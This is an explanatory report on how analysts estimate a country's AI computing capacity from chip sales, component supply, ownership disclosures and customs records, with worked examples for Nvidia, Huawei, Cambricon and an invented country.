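# Estimating a country's AI computing capacity from electricity, chip import and supply-chain data

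## What national AI computing capacity means and which records bear on it

A country's AI computing capacity is the stock of specialised hardware that its companies, universities and public bodies can use to build and run AI models. Few governments publish a count, so outsiders estimate it from records kept for other purposes, such as chip makers' accounts, customs declarations, export licences and electricity-use data.

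Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and nobody can judge what the restrictions achieve without a rough idea of how many chips China has despite them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to estimate the total, argues that views on export controls are guesswork without a credible number.

Proposals for international agreements have the same need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international registry of AI chips and hardware limits on how many chips anyone can connect, though the co-authors differ over which such measures are desirable. The paper argues for regulating hardware because it is physical and comes from very few suppliers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share. It also calls computing power easy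 to measure, report and verify, which is true for a data centre's owner but less so for an outsider. ChinaTalk, for example, claimed confidence in its own total for China only to within an order of magnitude.

### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. It can carry out many more simple calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections. A cluster is a group of chips that can work as a single machine.

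The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the cluster processes the training data and adjusts the weights over many cycles. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. During inference, the finished model applies its weights to new input, such as a question a user types into a chatbot.

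One training run takes far more computing than answering one query. But developers train a model only a few times and users query it constantly, so inference usually uses more computing than training over a model's whole life, according to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). An H100 can do either job, so finding one in a data centre doesn't show whether it is being used for training or inference.

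### Four quantities under one name

"China's compute" or "France's compute" can mean the chips inside the country, the chips its firms own, the chips its firms can use, or the chips running training jobs for its firms. The table uses an invented country, Norland, to show how much these counts can differ. Every chip in the table is the same model to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group of chips | Inside Norland | Owned by its firms | Usable by its firms | Training for its firms |
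|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland firms' own chips, at home | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Foreign cloud company's chips in Norland, rented to Norland firms | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Foreign cloud company's chips in Norland, rented to foreigners | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norland firms' own chips, abroad | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Chips abroad that Norland firms rent | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
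| Total | 100,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 | 35,000 |

An inspector visiting every data centre in Norland would count 100,000 chips, while an accountant adding up the assets of Norland's companies would count 90,000. A foreign ministry worried about what those companies could do would use the 150,000 figure. Someone checking a treaty on large training runs would use the 35,000 figure, but the inspector could have found at most 15,000 of those chips because the rest are in other countries. Renting chips in another country through a cloud service, as Norland's firms do in the last row, is called remote access.

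The OECD defined national AI compute capacity as all the resources that can support AI development and use towards national policy goals, which comes closest to the third column. It told governments to decide for themselves whether chips still count as domestic when a foreign company owns them or when they are located in another country.

Among companies, there is a large gap between the AI hardware they own and the hardware they use. Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes open estimates of the world's AI hardware. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, though OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. Only part of this computing goes to training. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development. If 2024 is a guide,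 most of the research half went to experiments, and the rest went to the final training runs that produce a released model.

Published national figures measure different quantities, and their labels seldom make clear which. Epoch AI's chip ownership data uses "China" for chips that companies based in mainland China bought through official channels. It puts smuggled chips in a separate category, which is off by default, and excludes rented computing. ChinaTalk counts chips inside China, however they got there, plus those that Chinese firms access abroad, which make up more than a third of its total. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted only verified Chinese systems and told readers to treat the result as a lower bound. Because of these differences in scope, the figures can differ by a million H100-equivalents without any of them being wrong.

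People disagree about whether chips abroad belong in the fourth column. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use theirs for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader commented beneath the article that this delay should not be a barrier to training, and that rules against moving Chinese users' data out of the country are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument about the delay is more convincing, because chips in training exchange data mostly with one another inside the same building, and the engineer can start the run from anywhere.

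### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ in speed by a factor of ten or more, so a bare count says little. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a fraction or multiple of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, multiplies by the number of such chips, and adds up the results for all models:

H100e = Σ nᵢ × (sᵢ / s_H100)

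Here nᵢ is the number of chips of model i, sᵢ is the peak 8-bit speed of that model, and s_H100 is the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. 8-bit arithmetic uses numbers that are 8 bits long; shorter numbers make calculations faster but less precise. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

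Converting to H100 equivalents (H100e) can also make a chip count much smaller. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after American rules tightened in October 2023, and kept its arithmetic speed low enough to comply. Chinese customers had probably bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when sales stopped, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk. Each counts as about 0.15 of an H100, which gives about 224,000 H100e. Both totals are rounded outputs of a statistical model. The H800, an earlier chip for the same market, matched the H100's arithmetic speed, so China's roughly 116,000 H800s count as 116,000 H100e. China bought about thirteen times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice the capacity from them.

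The same effect appears in national shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China's share is about 18% by number of chips. The average AI chip in China is therefore roughly half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A share reported without its unit could be either figure.

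The H100e formula omits networking and memory, and these omissions matter most for China. American rules forced Nvidia to slow the connections between H800 chips, which hampers large clusters, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. The H800 still counts the same as an H100. Memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users, although it scores 0.15 H100e.

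A chip's specified peak speed does not guarantee the speed that engineers get in practice, which depends on software. ChinaTalk treats it as an open question whether Huawei's chips reach their specified speeds in practice.

In 2023 the OECD concluded that no single unit could cover every part of AI computing, and estimators have since begun to publish a second measure alongside the first. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The H100e remains a reasonable unit for estimating what a country could train, with the caveat about networking, but it undervalues a fleet with many H20s if the question is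 how many users the country could serve.

### What governments themselves count

The OECD wrote in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute capacity. Of the organisations that answered its survey, 27% measured their AI computing, 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it, and 20% did not know whether they did. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* found that few leaders had the right information on the computing capacity their countries had.

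The OECD has since tried to fill the gap by counting cloud regions, the places where large cloud companies offer computing for rent, because they are easier to count. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (October 2025), sets out the method, which also records the types of chip each region offers. A 2023 pilot, summarised in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, found 187 such regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries hosted public cloud chips fit for training advanced models, and four more had chips fit only for running them.

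The OECD's method records where AI computing is available but cannot measure how much there is. The OECD now collects the data automatically and grades each location by the best chip on offer there, so a site with a handful of Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, gets the same top grade as one with fifty thousand of the far newer B300. The method does not cover private clusters or government machines. The OECD acknowledges that the data lack quantities, and plans to add energy consumption and estimates of data-centre capacity.

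The 2023 finding therefore still holds for official, comparable counts of chips. Governments do sometimes announce totals. Another ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). The reader did not say at what precision. An H100 delivers about 2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits and about 1 at 16 bits, so the total could equal about 800,000 H100e or 1.6 million.

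### The records outsiders use

The available records cover different stages of a chip's life, starting with its components. An AI chip combines a processor cut from a silicon wafer with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data, and a packaging step joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks all of these. The supply of the scarcest component limits how many chips a manufacturer can have made, but it does not show who bought them.

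Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. A vendor's accounts show its revenue, and researchers use prices to infer how many chips it sold. They must also infer who the final owner is, because vendors book a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI adds that weeks or months can pass between delivery and the day a cluster starts work.

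When chips cross a border, customs officers record their declared value, their HS code (the number used to classify goods), and usually their weight or quantity. According to World Trade Atlas, these codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. A customs record is therefore direct evidence that goods of some broad class moved between two countries, but only circumstantial evidence that the goods included AI chips.

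Export licences show what a government allowed a named buyer to receive. In an end-use check, an official visits to confirm that an item is where the exporter said it would be, which shows only whether it was there that day. Neither record covers chips that sellers shipped without seeking a licence, except indirectly, when inspectors find items missing.

Electricity meters record the power a site draws once its chips are running. Estimating the number of chips from that figure requires assumptions about the chip model and about overheads, which Epoch AI estimates roughly double the chips' own consumption. Satellite images show a site's building, cooling equipment and power lines, often before it opens, but not the chips inside. Analysts can use the images to estimate how much hardware the site could support.

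These records are not equally useful for filling in the four columns of the Norland table. Sales records mainly help establish who owns the chips. Customs data, inspections, electricity data and imagery help establish what is inside the country, but none of them directly shows whether a chip is training a model or serving users. The records are least useful for remote access, because its main trace is a rental contract between two companies. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, and none would give a figure.

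## Counting chips from sales and component supply

Analysts can count a company's chips by dividing its revenue by the price per chip, but only if the company publishes its sales. If it doesn't, they can work out how many chips could have been made from its supply of components. The first method works for Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's count. Analysts need the second for Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker.

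### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts with Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue. This covers all of Nvidia's mainstream AI chips and excludes gaming cards. It also includes networking (the cables and switches that connect chips), which the analyst has to subtract before estimating the number of chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing products. Dividing the larger figure by the price of a chip would overcount the chips by about 13%.

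A little of the remaining revenue comes from software and rented computing. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of it. The next step is to split the hardware revenue between chip models. Nvidia doesn't do this consistently in its accounts, but its executives give many of the proportions when they discuss results with investors. The analyst then divides each model's revenue by its average price and converts the count to H100-equivalents:

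H100e = Σ (R × fᵢ / pᵢ) × (sᵢ / s_H100)

R is the hardware revenue, fᵢ is the share of it from model i, and pᵢ is that model's average price. The last bracket is the ratio of peak 8-bit speeds from the definition of the H100e.

Price is the weakest input, because Nvidia no longer publishes list prices for its main AI chips. Press and analyst reports put the price of an H100 between about $20,000 and $40,000. They differ partly because some quote the price of the chip alone and others quote its share of the price of a whole server. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight chips in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per chip. Nvidia earns the higher amount only when it sells the whole server, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers. Epoch AI widens its price ranges instead of trying to determine how many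 servers Nvidia sells itself. For 2024, it uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200.

### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

In the three months to 26 January 2025, Nvidia was moving from Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell chips (mainly the B200), and still selling the H20 to China. Blackwell brought in $11 billion, which Epoch AI puts at about 33% of the total. That makes the total about $33 billion, or $32.3 billion after subtracting 3% for software and rented computing. The H20 made up about 13% of revenue while Nvidia could sell it, which leaves 54% for the H100 and H200. Dividing these amounts by Epoch AI's price ranges gives the chip counts in the table. The middle count uses the geometric mean of each range.

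| Chip | Share of revenue | Revenue | Price range | Chips, middle count | Chips, at the two prices | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 33% | $10.7bn | $33,000–42,000 | 287,000 | 254,000–323,000 | 724,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 54% | $17.5bn | $25,000–32,000 | 619,000 | 546,000–698,000 | 619,000 |
| H20 | 13% | $4.2bn | $10,000–15,000 | 344,000 | 280,000–420,000 | 52,000 |
| Total | 100% | $32.3bn | | 1,250,000 | | 1,395,000 |

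The B200 brought in a third of the revenue and made up less than a quarter of the chips, but it supplied just over half of the capacity. The H20 made up more than a quarter of the chips but supplied less than 4% of the capacity. An error in the B200's price therefore affects the capacity estimate far more than an error in the H20's price.

Epoch AI reports by calendar quarter, and about 71% of Nvidia's fiscal quarter fell in 2024. Blackwell sales had barely begun before that fiscal quarter, so the table implies about 205,000 B200s for the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's published figure is 201,198, with a 90% interval of 171,886 to 234,850. Both calculations use the same prices and shares, so the close match confirms the arithmetic without testing those inputs.

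The published interval comes from a simulation that repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range and calculates the number of chips. The median is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval. Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The errors probably won't cancel when an analyst adds up several quarters, because an assumed price that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next.

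Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one independent check on estimates of the company's chip sales when he disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" outside China. Huang was counting dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and each Blackwell package contains two, so the 6 million GPUs were 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, the latter about 15% too low. The model may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. An error of that size is small for this subject, and few other chip makers have disclosed enough to test an estimate so directly.

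### Makers that disclose less

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which handles their detailed design and arranges their manufacture. Neither company publishes the number of TPUs sold. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors, $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and takes the 65–70% that came from custom chips. It then subtracts the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

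Epoch AI has to estimate the price from the cost of production. It adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the sale price as gross profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. For the newest TPU, the v7, this method gives a median price of about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

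Epoch AI's clearest miss was its estimate of Amazon's chips. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large data centres and an assumption about their share of the total. In a note in its data table, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments had exceeded 2 million. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of just over 1.4 million, which Epoch AI now uses. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and the error of 1.1 million chips, or roughly 740,000 H100e, was larger than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire chip output in 2025.

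Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer listed in Shanghai, are easier to count than Amazon's. Cambricon reported sales of 117,436 units across all its products in 2025, but didn't list its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, separately. Its other chips are small and cheap, with total sales of only 3.39 million yuan. At about 471 yuan each, the price Epoch AI derives from the previous year's figures, Cambricon sold about 7,200 of them, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Even if 471 yuan were twice the true price, the Siyuan estimate would fall by only about 7%.

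Epoch AI's figure of about 25,000 Siyuan 590s for 2024 is less certain. It comes from Cambricon's production total, which also covers every product. Epoch AI counts the whole total as Siyuan 590s because outside estimates gave nearly the same number. Each Siyuan 590 counts as about 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon's 2025 sales come to only about 29,000 H100e.

### Assigning chips to owners and countries

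Estimating one country's share of a global chip count requires working out who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners data begins with the hyperscalers, the largest American operators of data centres: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from such customers, usually about half. In most quarters it gave the share for "large cloud service providers", a group that excludes Meta, but in the quarter that ended in January 2026 it gave the share for "hyperscalers", which includes Meta. About 50% for the first group implies about 60% once Meta is added.

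Analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Epoch AI had no new analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the earlier ones to fit Nvidia's disclosures and each company's capital spending. The adjusted shares were about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, they receive (1 − hd) / (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If h is 50% and d is between 5% and 10%, they receive 3–6% more chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the revenue shares.

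Chinese purchases are easier to separate, because Nvidia made special models for China. Epoch AI assigns every H20, H800 and A800 (a version of the older A100) to Chinese customers. This is nearly right. Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but at $12,000 each that is only about 42,000 chips, or 6,000 H100e. The H800 and A800 counts are less certain, because Nvidia never published revenue for either model and Epoch AI had to estimate them from China's share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI also assigns all of Huawei's chips to China, because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

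The procedure works much less well for other countries. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources but doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't cover where chips are located, so a Microsoft data centre in Europe appears only as part of Microsoft's total. An analyst can use sales records to estimate roughly how many chips exist in the world, but needs other records to estimate how many are in France.

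### What 20.2 million means

In January 2026 Epoch AI announced that the world's AI chips had passed 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January. That total used Nvidia data only up to October 2025. Epoch AI's later total, for the end of 2025, is 20.2 million. It includes chips that makers had already sold before the January announcement, so the increase doesn't measure growth since then. Epoch AI also found that capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling roughly every seven months, so totals quickly go out of date.

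Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on how to enforce international AI agreements, set out how much of the 20.2 million Epoch AI had traced:

| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China, all customers together | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The paper describes these as numbers of "chips", but they are H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the 20.2 million must also be in H100e. The table's 1.12 million for China is also too low to be a count of chips, because Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s alone. Adding the roughly 1.25 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei for 2024 and 2025 brings their total to well over 2.7 million chips.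 Someone who planned inspections from the paper's wording would expect to find less than half of the actual chips.

Much of the 3.36 million probably belongs to companies that aren't hiding, because Epoch AI tracks only the largest buyers individually. The other buyers include dozens of "neoclouds" (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), the sovereign AI projects, and Tesla, which has publicly claimed 120,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden data centres. That is possible, but a researcher with more time could identify the owners of many of these chips from company filings. Smuggled chips would also be part of the 3.36 million, because Epoch AI assumes that they passed through smaller buyers and not through the hyperscalers.

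### Counting the scarcest component

The second procedure starts from the processor dies (called logic dies), the memory stacks and the packaging capacity that a maker can get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the leading packaging process, which belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It sets the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. The analyst calculates how many chips each of the three inputs would allow and takes the lowest number:

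N = y × min(D / d, M / m, K)

N is the number of finished chips. D is the number of working dies available, and d is the number each chip needs. M and m are the same quantities for memory stacks. K is the number of packages the line can start, and y is the share that survive packaging. This share applies to all three limits because a failed package usually destroys the die and memory inside it.

To estimate chip production from a count of wafers, an analyst first multiplies the count by the number of dies per wafer and by the share of dies that work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components data puts that share at 50–85% for advanced chips, lower for large dies than for small ones. Packaging losses are 1–5% in TSMC's mature process and higher in newer processes.

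An estimate from component supply gives an upper limit on chip output, which is close to the true figure only when the limiting component is scarce and used for nothing else. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used roughly nine-tenths of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging. They used only about 10% of the most advanced logic production by Epoch AI's methodology, or 12% according to a separate Epoch AI analysis, so an estimate of their output from advanced logic wafers alone would be eight to ten times too high. Apple alone probably takes more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four together.

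The scarcest input also changes. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used 98–99% of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its lines, and their share fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Memory became scarcer over the same period, partly because newer chips use much more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288, so the memory needed for 100 H100s is enough for only about 28 B300s. An estimate of the maximum number of chips that could be made will therefore be wrong if it uses last year's bottleneck or last year's memory per chip.

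Component counts for TSMC's customers also depend on an assumed price. TSMC reports its revenue from each type of wafer, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an assumed price per wafer to estimate how many were sold. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre wafers, which at $20,000 each gives about 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000.

### The limits on Huawei's Ascend chips

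Analysts can't get a usable figure for AI chip sales from Huawei's accounts. Huawei's two main models in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one main logic die, and the 910C, which combines two. Huawei got some of the dies from TSMC through a proxy company that ordered them, and the rest from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. It also imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States restricted exports of it to China in December 2024, so Huawei's later output depended heavily on its stockpile.

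Huawei doesn't publish its component stocks or the share of its chips that survive packaging, so the amounts in the next table are invented, and chosen to give results near published estimates. The table assumes that Huawei makes only 910Cs, that each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks, and that 80% of packages survive.

| Input | Assumed amount | Needed per chip | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
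| Dies, SMIC's output for the year only | 500,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| Dies, with 1.3 million from a TSMC stock | 1,800,000 | 2 | 720,000 |
| Memory stacks | 6,000,000 | 8 | 600,000 |
| Packages the line can start | 900,000 | 1 | 720,000 |

With the TSMC stock included, Huawei could make 600,000 chips that year, limited by memory. Without that stock, the supply of dies would limit production to 200,000 chips, which is what China's own factories could sustain.

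In this example, the year's production also uses up all the memory and leaves only 300,000 dies. Huawei's output the next year depends on new dies and new memory, regardless of how much it produced the year before. An analyst can extrapolate Nvidia's sales for a few quarters with some confidence, but the output of a company that relies on stockpiled parts can fall abruptly below its trend.

### Why the estimates for Huawei differ

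For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected output in detail by model. The brokerage Bernstein gave a figure for each model, the news agency Bloomberg reported one for the 910C only, and the US Commerce Department gave a single total. Epoch AI compared these estimates and chose its own figure. The next table shows the number of dies and the capacity implied by each estimate, at one die and about 0.35 H100e per 910B, and two dies and about 0.77 H100e per 910C.

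| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Dies in finished chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1.46 million | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | 0.6 million | 230,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for both models | | 0.2–0.4 million | 70,000–150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.4 million | 530,000 |

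SemiAnalysis and Bernstein have similar chip totals, 805,000 and 700,000, and most of the gap in capacity comes from how they divide those totals between the 910B and the 910C. The 910C counts for more than twice as much as the 910B, so counting 300,000 chips as one model instead of the other changes the result by about 126,000 H100e. Bloomberg's estimate is low partly because it leaves out the 910B.

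The Commerce Department's figure needs a different explanation. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips that China could make entirely with its own supply chain. If so, it can be consistent with the higher estimates. Even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would contain only 400,000 dies, while Epoch AI's estimate for the same year requires 1.4 million. So at least a million of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips would have come from outside that supply chain, not counting any that failed in packaging, and the TSMC stock is the obvious source. If the department's figure was meant to cover everything Huawei could make, it and Epoch AI's estimate can't both be right.

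Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for its 910C figures because the firm specialises in semiconductors and its work was much more detailed than the figures reported in the press. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a source, but they don't make Epoch AI's figures an independent count. In its data table, Epoch AI warns against taking the intervals on Huawei's units too literally, since no revenue model supports them. The table also lists exactly 150,000 910Cs for every quarter of 2025. These figures are an annual estimate divided by four, so they don't show that production was steady.

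Most sources agree more closely on 2024. The Chinese outlet 36Kr, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein give about 400,000 to 450,000 910Bs, while the *Financial Times* gives 200,000. The figures for 2026 are plans. Bloomberg reported that Huawei meant to double its output of the 910C, which would bring it to 600,000 from Bloomberg's starting figure, but SemiAnalysis had already put 2025 output above that level. Estimates of growth in Huawei's production therefore need to take both years from one source, because otherwise half of the apparent growth may reflect disagreement between analysts.

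Cambricon's target for 2026, also reported by Bloomberg, is 500,000 chips, more than four times its 2025 sales of the Siyuan 590. Up to 300,000 of the chips would be the Siyuan 590 or its successor, the 690. Cambricon and Huawei both buy their chips from SMIC, so their plans may compete for the same factory capacity, and adding their targets together could count some of that capacity twice.

### From chips made to chips in use

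Component records count chips when they are made, so they include unsold chips that sales records leave out. After the United States blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of unsold stock. Companies value stock at production cost, so Epoch AI divided that sum by the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with outside reports. Dividing by the selling price of about $12,000 would have given fewer than 160,000.

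Estimates can also wrongly include unsold chips in a country's total. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers pending export approval. Measured in H100e, that stock exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2025 output. But Epoch AI found that shipments hadn't begun by the end of Nvidia's January 2026 quarter, so no country's 2025 total should include these chips.

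Sales records also include chips that aren't in use yet. For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, Epoch AI assumes that the delay between purchase and use fell from about three months in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of that year. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a three-month delay means that about 26% of the chips ever sold aren't running yet, and a five-week delay means about 11%. The correction is smaller for a country whose stock is growing more slowly.

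Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. Chips typically last three to six years, so some from 2022 have probably been retired already. This has little effect on the world total, because sales in the last two years were much larger than earlier sales. Retirements would take a larger share of the total in a country that bought most of its chips early and then lost access to new ones, so the analyst should model them in that case.

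Finally, the conversion to H100e relies on manufacturers' specifications without verifying them, and Huawei's are incomplete. Sources give the 910B's 16-bit speed as anything from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so it assumes that the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which is plausible because the 910B is. If the 910C were no faster at 8 bits, its contribution for 2025 would halve, from 460,000 to 230,000 H100e, with no change in the number of chips. That difference is larger than the width of Epoch AI's published interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, and resolving it would require measuring the chip's speed rather than getting better production data.

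## Reading customs data on chips and servers

Chip makers' accounts show who paid for chips but seldom which country received them. Customs records partly fill that gap, because every declaration names a partner country. They are some of the best public evidence for places like Malaysia, which Nvidia doesn't list separately in its accounts. But customs product codes are broad, so the analyst must estimate what share of a trade flow is AI chips.

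### From a shipment to a statistic

When a company in Taiwan ships a server abroad, it enters the country of final destination in Box 9 of its export declaration, according to VATupdate (2025), which summarised a notice from Taiwan's finance ministry. The ministry listed common mistakes, such as confusing countries with similar names or mistyping a country code. The importer files a separate declaration when the server arrives. Statistical offices in each country then add up the declarations by product code, partner country and month, and publish the totals without company names.

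Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia are therefore the sum of what exporters declared. An exporter who knows that a server will continue to China can still declare Malaysia, and one who sells to a Malaysian distributor may not know where the server will go next.

The first four digits of an HS code are the heading. Heading 8471 covers computers of every kind, and two more digits narrow the category. Each country then adds its own digits, for a total of ten in the United States, so an analyst comparing countries can use only the first six. Some public databases give only four.

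### The four codes that matter

| Code | Covers | AI hardware in it | What shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers and racks | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Baseboards that hold several AI chips and their connections | Computer units that fit no narrower code |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Boards with a single AI chip | Gaming graphics cards, cryptocurrency-mining boards, other computer parts |
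| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips not yet mounted on a board | Processors for laptops, phones, cars and much else |

Laptops have their own code, 8471.30, so they contaminate a figure only when it covers the whole of heading 8471.

Ordinary servers are harder to remove because they can share a tariff code with AI servers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 AI chips in 18 trays, under 8471.50.0150 (*The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, 2026). Three days later, it gave an ordinary server the same code (*The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland*, 2026). Quantities don't help much either. Suppose a month's trade under this code consists of one rack worth $3.5 million and 700 ordinary servers worth $5,000 each. The average value is about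 $10,000 per unit, which could also be the average for a month of good ordinary servers with no AI rack.

Code 8473.30 is just as mixed. The agency assigned an external graphics unit to it in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). The US Court of International Trade also placed cryptocurrency-mining boards built around a graphics chip under this code, according to the trade-law firm ST&R. Classifiers also disagree about which code covers AI chips. Nvidia uses 8473.30 for its AI chips and graphics cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, but Wove's tariff-lookup page *NVIDIA A100 Tensor Core GPU from China* lists the A100 under 8471.50.

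The processor code, 8542.31, is the least useful of the four for tracking AI chips, because ordinary processors evidently far outweigh AI chips in its totals. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) nevertheless uses it as a proxy for them. World imports under the code were $304 billion in 2023, against $35 billion under 8471.80. They had fallen 15% from 2022, while the world's AI computing capacity was roughly tripling each year.

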